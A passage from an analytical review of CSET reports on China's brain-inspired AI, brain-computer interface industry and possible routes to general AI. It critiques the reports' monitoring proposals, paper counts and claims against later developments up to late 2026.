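The two recommendations could also conflict. The United States would approach as partners the same scientists whose papers, jobs and foreign contacts its analysts would track. If those scientists came to see openness as a risk, they might publish and travel less, which would weaken both policies. The danger is smaller if the monitoring body works openly and covers every country, as the words "or anyone's" in the recommendation allow.

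### The China Brain Project after 2020

The government approved the China Brain Project, the flagship of the national programme, in 2016, but the project took much longer to start than the 2020 report implies. Lu's *China Brain Project* dates the launch to September 2021, after six years of preparation and a year after Hannas and colleagues published their survey of the programme. Local governments and other funders were already paying for brain research, but the project's own grants cannot explain the growth in papers after 2016.

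The first phase had 59 projects and a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan. A 2022 *Science* article, excerpted in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)* (2022), gives a total of 5 billion yuan ($746 million) under the five-year plan then in force. The American BRAIN Initiative had awarded $2.4 billion by 2021. The Chinese project was therefore large but had less money than the American one, although later plans would probably add more, according to the article.

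Only one of the project's five research directions covers brain-inspired computing and BCIs. The others are the principles of cognition, cognitive disorders, brain development in children and adolescents, and technology platforms. Lu describes work on brain-inspired chips and computational models of cognition, but gives far more space to a health platform that is meant to recruit more than 100,000 people. AI appears there mainly as a tool for predicting and diagnosing disease. This supports the view that much of the national brain programme is medicine and basic biology.

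Chinese scientists have moved from joining international brain-mapping work to leading it. In September 2025 Pu Muming, the Shanghai neuroscientist who helped shape the China Brain Project, launched a 25-year consortium to map the brains of marmosets, macaques and people. The consortium began with nine institutions from seven countries, according to *Science*'s *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* (2025). Its members want to catalogue every cell type, the genes each one uses and where its fibres run.

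The consortium benefits from China's looser limits on experiments with monkeys, one of the advantages that Hannas and colleagues identified. Pu told *Science* that imaging centres in Suzhou, Hainan and Shenzhen also give the country an edge. The consortium has not yet achieved its aims. A macaque's brain has about 13 billion cells, and the Chinese authorities had not decided how much they would pay. Marcello Rosa, a member from Monash University in Australia, admitted that one could dismiss some of the aims as unattainable even in 25 years, but thought the organisers were working through the technical problems systematically.

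### From brain-inspired AI to implants

Chinese policymakers continued to support brain-inspired research. The 2021 five-year plan placed brain science and brain-inspired research fourth among seven frontier fields. In January 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of Future Industries*, which named brain-inspired technologies as a focus alongside quantum computing.

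Since then, BCIs have received the most specific industrial support. In the summer of 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and six other government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry*. They want electrodes, chips and complete devices to reach an advanced international level by 2027, and two or three companies to have global influence by 2030. They expect products for factories and consumers as well as for medicine.

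China's legislature approved the current five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In Euclera's translation, the chapter on new industries lists BCIs, quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G as future sources of growth, but not brain-inspired computing. This suggests that the planners considered BCIs the closest to market of the three fields, though the omission is weak evidence about basic research because the chapter is about industry. The chapter names only medical uses for BCIs: diagnosing and treating brain disease, restoring movement and monitoring health.

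The day after the vote, the national regulator approved NEO, a brain implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted the first commercial one on 13 July, according to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* calls the approval a world first for people with spinal cord injuries. No American company had a BCI approved for commercial sale at the time, though Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trial by January 2026.

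This is a large change from 2020, when Jennifer Wang knew of few Chinese studies with implants in people. It also fits the report's expectation that medical demand would drive the research.

NEO is a modest device, the size of a coin, with eight electrodes. The Next Web stresses that it rests on the brain's outer membrane and does not enter the brain. It controls a glove that helps the wearer grasp. The regulator approved it only for people who still have some movement in the upper arm.

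Doctors tested NEO in 32 patients whose recovery had stalled. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all of them, but not by how much. The university is affiliated with the hospital that led the trial, and its account mentions no comparison group. One patient trained for at least six hours a day, and that much exercise might have helped even without an implant. He could later write his name with the device removed, which suggests that the treatment works partly by retraining his own nerves, and this is very different from permanently merging him with a machine.

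Other devices are following. In July 2026 a more invasive implant from NeuroXess, which sits beneath the membrane, entered a fast-track review (Qi, 2026, *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*). In October the regulator approved an implant that restores some hearing by stimulating the brainstem (People's Daily Online, 2026, *中国初の埋め込み型聴覚神経インターフェース製品が正式承認*). Regulators are also writing rules for the AI inside such devices. Requirements for collecting, labelling and storing brain recordings take effect in September 2027 (Du and Li, 2026, *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*).

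Military interest is harder to assess. Wang noted in 2020 that Chinese implant studies often came from military as well as civilian hospitals. The Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push* describes Qiyuan Lab, a Beijing AI laboratory under Liao Xiangke, a major general in the People's Liberation Army. The lab has stepped up its recruitment for BCI research since 2023. By March 2025 it was seeking interns for BCI and brain imaging, as well as a supervisor for an animal-testing facility.

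These advertisements are good evidence that a laboratory with military leadership wants to work on BCIs. They don't show what it has built or whether the work is meant for soldiers or patients. In November 2024, Liao named large language models as the laboratory's main focus. Qiyuan is also a fair test of open-source monitoring, because analysts could follow its plans through a public jobs website, but they can't see its results and almost none of its current staff disclose where they work.

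### The American response

American policy has moved away from the report's advice to cooperate. Tensions with China have kept US institutions out of Pu's brain-mapping consortium, although American scientists take part as individuals. Hongkui Zeng, who directs brain science at the Allen Institute, told *Science* that the two countries' efforts were "highly complementary" but that her institute could not collaborate directly for now. The United States loses both a partner and a source of information, since members of a project learn things about it that don't appear in its papers.

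Congress's own advisers on China have not followed the advice against a race either. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal, in the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, includes long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies. The commission's key findings on AI are milder than the proposal suggests. In them, the commission credits China with rapid progress but "mixed success" and judges that the United States leads in AI models, advanced chips and computing power. The findings do not mention a Chinese programme to build AGI, and whether one exists is disputed.

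It is unclear whether any part of the US government has taken up the monitoring proposal. The commission's chapter recommends import restrictions, limits on Chinese investors and a plan for quantum supply chains, but no open-source monitoring body. CSET built a pilot system in 2022, and its analysts were still briefing senior officials on China's AI plans when The Washington Times reported on their work in July 2025. Officials might seek such briefings even if they had a monitoring body, so the briefings are only weak evidence that the government still lacked one.

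## Later CSET reports on China's routes to general AI

CSET's pilot monitoring system came out of *China's Advanced AI Research*, a July 2022 report by Hannas and colleagues. The report added mainstream machine learning, which received most of the money and attention in China as elsewhere, to the three brain-based fields in their 2020 survey. The team now treated all four as possible routes to a single goal it called "general AI".

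The team dropped "AGI" because the term ties the goal to human beings. The team thought this comparison brought in emotion, consciousness and morality, which a capable machine may not need. It used "general AI" to mean broadly capable software that can act by itself in new situations, and the phrase follows the word order of the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The new definition avoids a real confusion, but it has no threshold to test a machine against, such as matching people at most tasks. "Broadly capable" might already describe GPT-3, the language model that the team gave as an example of the trend.

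The new name did not last. By 2023 the team treated the two terms as equivalent, and two of its three 2025 reports have "AGI" in the title. In *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, Hannas and Chang told Kuo that Chinese documents use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and that both countries mean the same "endgame" by them.

### The pilot monitoring system

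To build the system, Hannas and colleagues started with a list of about 30 Chinese organisations and the people who worked there. They added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at the brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found in a limited search of Chinese journals. They entered these into a database that linked people with organisations.

Next they drew up three lists of things to watch for. One contained general signs, such as new buildings, the arrival of foreign specialists, a researcher's disappearance from view or increased breeding of laboratory monkeys. Another contained research topics that might cause problems, and the third contained Chinese and English keywords. Software periodically searched the database, a large collection of scholarly literature, and news and web pages for the keywords. Analysts then sorted through the alerts.

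The lists are more specific than the undefined "danger points" of 2020. They still include no threshold for how many papers or new laboratories should cause alarm, and the team said it was not yet trying to measure progress. A working version would have needed only 11 staff, six of them linguists, while the team estimated that China had 100,000 people following American technology.

The team's example of a success was Xiamen University in south-eastern China. The AGI researcher Hugo de Garis had run an artificial-brain project there from 2008 to 2011, but a 2017 survey of the world's AGI programmes no longer listed the university. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, it found a new AI institute there with an unusually large number of tenure-track posts. Xiamen's researchers had written 93 papers with the technology company Tencent. One professor described "catastrophic forgetting",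 a neural network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones, as the problem to solve on the way to AGI.

Hannas and colleagues admitted that they had not found a "hot" AGI programme at Xiamen, but thought this was probably "a distinction without a difference". The difference matters a great deal for a warning system. Much of their evidence, such as machine-vision research and joint papers with big companies, would fit almost any large AI department, so a system that counts such signs as a success will raise many false alarms.

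They reported that they had overlooked Wuhan, a city in central China. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese institutions by the number of AI papers in CNKI journals and were surprised to find three from Wuhan in the top 20. They had also missed the opening of the city's AI computing centre that May. In the same month, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the electronics company Huawei and a local development zone announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" there.

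All of this was public, and some of it was already in the team's files. The team had noticed the unusually large brain-mapping grants to Wuhan scientists in 2020 but set them aside as outliers. More data would not have corrected that judgement. The main development was Zidong Taichu, the Institute of Automation's project in Wuhan. It is a large model of text, images and sound that was inspired by GPT-3 and is not brain-based.

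### Counting the research

In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), CSET searched scientific papers for evidence that China was working towards general AI. Hannas, Chang and two colleagues collected 850 papers, most from 2018 to 2022, on abilities they thought would lead to general AI, including memory, reasoning and learning from few examples. An expert helped them choose these papers by content, whereas the 2020 report had classified 352 papers by keyword.

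The new collection covers much more than the strong kind of brain-inspired AI, because the team kept ordinary machine-learning papers that aimed at a human mental skill, even if they didn't use biology. The team found work on every ability on its list and concluded that China's effort was genuine, but it had searched for those abilities by name, so it was almost certain to find work on each. It also discarded thousands of papers on routine applications and didn't compare China with other countries, so the 850 papers can't show what share of Chinese AI this research made up or whether China was ahead.

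The most striking figure in the study is that five Beijing institutions "account for 587, or 70 percent" of the papers. The 587 is the sum of their separate totals:

| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Peking University | 153 |
| Institute of Automation | 152 |
| Tsinghua University | 139 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 104 |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | 39 |
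| **Sum** | **587** |

Dividing 587 by 850 gives 69 per cent, but this is the five institutions' combined share only if no paper belongs to two of them. Many probably do, because the team recorded up to two Chinese affiliations for each author and usually three authors for each paper. For example, Xu Bo, one of the most prolific authors, directs the Institute of Automation and is also a dean at the Academy's university, and Yang Yaodong works at both BIGAI and Peking University.

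The true share could be from 18 per cent, if Peking University contributed to all the others' papers, to 69 per cent. The study's average of 3.9 papers for each of the 370 Chinese institutions gives a better idea of the overlap. That makes about 1,440 in total, so each paper is counted 1.7 times on average. The five institutions' 587 is 41 per cent of that total.

Beijing was probably still the main centre, since the leading institution elsewhere, Zhejiang University, had only 61 papers. But the search may have favoured the capital, because one of the English-language journals the team searched, *Machine Intelligence Research*, belongs to the Beijing-based Institute of Automation.

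The next study turned to BCIs that might improve healthy people's abilities. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, asked two experts to judge each paper independently. Both experts, Jennifer Wang and the Georgetown neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, were also co-authors. They had to decide whether a paper showed a current or potential use of BCIs "for cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost functionality". The team then used the papers they chose to find others:

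| Step | Papers |
|---|---|
| Initial search, 2020–2022 | 1,562 |
| Both experts agreed | 106 |
| Added papers found separately | 141 |
| Added papers by the same authors' colleagues | 511 |
| Repeated the search with co-authors and references | 684 |
| Searched for 30 leading authors | 709 |
| Removed papers after a final review | 663 |

The independent judgements make this selection more rigorous than the earlier ones, but fewer than a sixth of the final papers came from the first round of agreement. In the next round, the team kept 109 papers that only one expert considered relevant. Finding papers through their co-authors also favours large, well-connected groups, which may exaggerate the lead of Tianjin University, the top institution with 95 papers. The experts also reviewed 346 patent records and kept 114.

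Hannas and colleagues concluded that Chinese BCI research was comparable in sophistication to American and British work and put China in a position to merge human and machine intelligence. The experts' assessments support the first claim better than the second. Most of the papers used electrodes on the scalp, and an unusually large number tried to detect emotions. Riesenhuber thought such devices could already extract private information about a healthy person's mood, attention or fatigue, but that using them to fly drones was a "gimmick" for now because hand controls worked much better.

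He was more optimistic about implants. Chinese teams were working on every stage, from flexible electrodes to wireless transmission, and he thought it highly likely that less invasive, high-capacity devices would arrive soon. The more immediate concern in the study is therefore surveillance. Chinese schools had already tried headsets that monitored pupils' concentration, until media criticism ended the trial.

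### Alternatives to large language models

By January 2025 large language models dominated AI, and CSET's team was asking whether China had an alternative to them. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected objections from leading Chinese scientists. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, compared China's progress with language models to climbing Everest when the goal was the Moon. He thought that making the models larger would never give them an understanding of cause and effect. Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation was building a general AI platform on spiking neural networks and considered it essential to imitate the brain's structure.

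Others wanted to add to large models rather than replace them. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University, who had founded a language-model company, thought scaling up models still had "a long way to go" but that human-level AI would also need contact with the physical world. Huang Tiejun of Peking University wanted to combine large models with brain-inspired AI and robots.

The team also highlighted 24 Chinese papers as examples of research on the models' weaknesses. Only three have spiking networks in their titles. Several others are about improving language models, for instance by adapting them more efficiently to new tasks. The papers are good evidence that Chinese scientists knew the faults of large models, but much weaker evidence that they were abandoning such models.

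*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, May 2025) describes Wuhan, which the team had previously missed, as the test bed for a different kind of AGI, one that learns from a real environment instead of a fixed body of text. A Peking University institute in the city, with Zhu as chief scientist, was developing a "large-scale social simulator". Its developers say it models a virtual society of millions of people, using data about individuals, groups and public services, so that officials can test policies and receive early warning of problems. They expect the AI to become more intelligent as it helps to run the city.

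The simulator plainly could be used for social control, since Zhu listed monitoring the movement of people among its uses. Its link with AGI is speculative, because it rests mainly on the developers' own descriptions, and Hannas and colleagues report no test in which the simulator made an AI more capable. The other half of the Wuhan effort was Zidong Taichu, a model that by then had a claimed 100 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

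The December report, *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), traced growing official support for "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in a physical or simulated world. The premier's annual work report first mentioned it in March 2025, and Beijing's city government planned to put some 10,000 robots with embodied AI to work by 2027. Many Chinese scientists see embodied AI as a route to AGI because they think a machine that handles objects will learn things that text can't teach it.

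But embodied AI is not a clear alternative to large models. China's industry ministry and Beijing's plan both called for humanoid robots to have a "brain" based on large AI models. Pu Muming, the neuroscientist behind much of China's brain programme, said that a language model could serve as a robot's brain. Hannas and colleagues concede that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI" and that the research may simply produce more useful robots. Their report is the team's most recent in CSET's topic listing, and Hannas discussed its findings in February 2026 on the ChinaPower Podcast's *China’s Embodied AI* (2026).

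### Whether China is pursuing AGI

The CSET team assumes that the Chinese state wants AGI, but other specialists doubt this. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings, 2026). RAND, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that Chinese policymakers were not focused on winning a race to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) called the idea of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading.

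Hannas and Chang answered this view in "China's Artificial General Intelligence", an article for CSET. They agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society and that American companies focused too narrowly on language models, but argued that China was also pursuing AGI through large models, brain-inspired AI, BCIs and robots. In their view the two aims support each other, because AI working in factories and on streets also collects experience.

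Johnson (2025) made a similar case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation. Johnson called deployment and frontier research "inseparable pillars". Deployment brings growth and political support, while research gives China control of the technology. As evidence, Johnson traced official interest in AGI from the 2017 AI plan through BIGAI's founding in 2020 to the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025.

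The local evidence is strong. Beijing's 2023 measures had general AI in their title and called for "new paths" to it, and Shanghai issued a programme of AGI research tasks in April 2025. The national evidence is more ambiguous. None of the passages that Johnson quotes from the AI+ policy and a June 2025 ministry meeting uses the Chinese term for AGI. The policy passages refer to intelligent agents and scientific models, and the meeting passages refer to "general large models", which are not necessarily attempts at human-level AI.

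Both camps cite an April 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, to integrate AI innovation with industry. AEI's *China’s AI strategy adoption over AGI* takes the speech as a sign that adoption comes first. Johnson reads it as "tacit endorsement" of AGI, because Xi also called for advances in basic theory and for winning an advantage.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. China clearly pays for research whose stated aim is AGI, so Chan's claim is too sweeping if it covers every official body. But Johnson's description of AGI as a "top-priority project" goes further than the national documents he quotes. The account of embodied AI by MERICS, a German research institute on China, is more balanced. It lists growth and greater economic and military power among the benefits policymakers see, and AGI only as a possible one.

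### The varied routes against large models

In their January 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues suggested that pursuing several routes to general AI "may give China an advantage in the race". American companies had committed almost entirely to language models and might be slow to change course if progress on these stalled. As a precedent, the report cited solar power, where early state investment gave China at least three-quarters of the world's panel production.

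The comparison with solar power is weak because solar panels already worked when China invested in making them cheaply, while nobody yet has a brain-based general AI to mass-produce. American companies could also learn from any Chinese breakthrough that was published, much as Hannas and colleagues said in 2020 that China gained from research abroad.

In July 2025 Hannas said that adding parameters would not produce human-level AI. Taken literally, this may be right, and progress since then does not refute it. The leading systems of late 2026 are built around large models, but they also depend on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training, and on tools such as software that runs code or checks proofs. By the January report's loose standard, reinforcement learning is itself "brain-inspired", because it copies how animals learn from rewards, so American companies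 had already borrowed one of the alternatives.

The broader claim that large models are a dead end has held up poorly. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that the models lacked a "reasoning engine" and might be good enough for cover letters and travel plans. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

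Large models have not reached human level at everything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's best public model scored 41 per cent on a test of paid freelance projects, so most of its work still fell short of a professional's. But the best system scored only 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025).

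Hannas and colleagues also stressed false answers, a weakness they described as a fixed property of large models. It is not fixed, since false answers remain common in some models but not in others. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that one leading model guessed 50 per cent of the time when it didn't know a fact, while another did so 4 per cent of the time.

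China's own best results have also come from large language models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the large language model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues cited the Chinese company DeepSeek's success with limited computing power as a reminder that China might have other routes to AGI. But DeepSeek's model is also a large language model, so its success is evidence for better algorithms within that approach and little evidence for routes based on brains or robots.

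To come as close to general AI as large models, a brain-based system would have to do well on the same broad tests, not just use less electricity or solve one problem that suits it. Hannas and colleagues name no such system in their January or December 2025 reports. The spiking-network papers they highlight deal with narrower problems, such as forgetting and cooperation between agents. A large language model with spiking units inside it might close the gap first, but its success would not show that China had found an alternative to large models.
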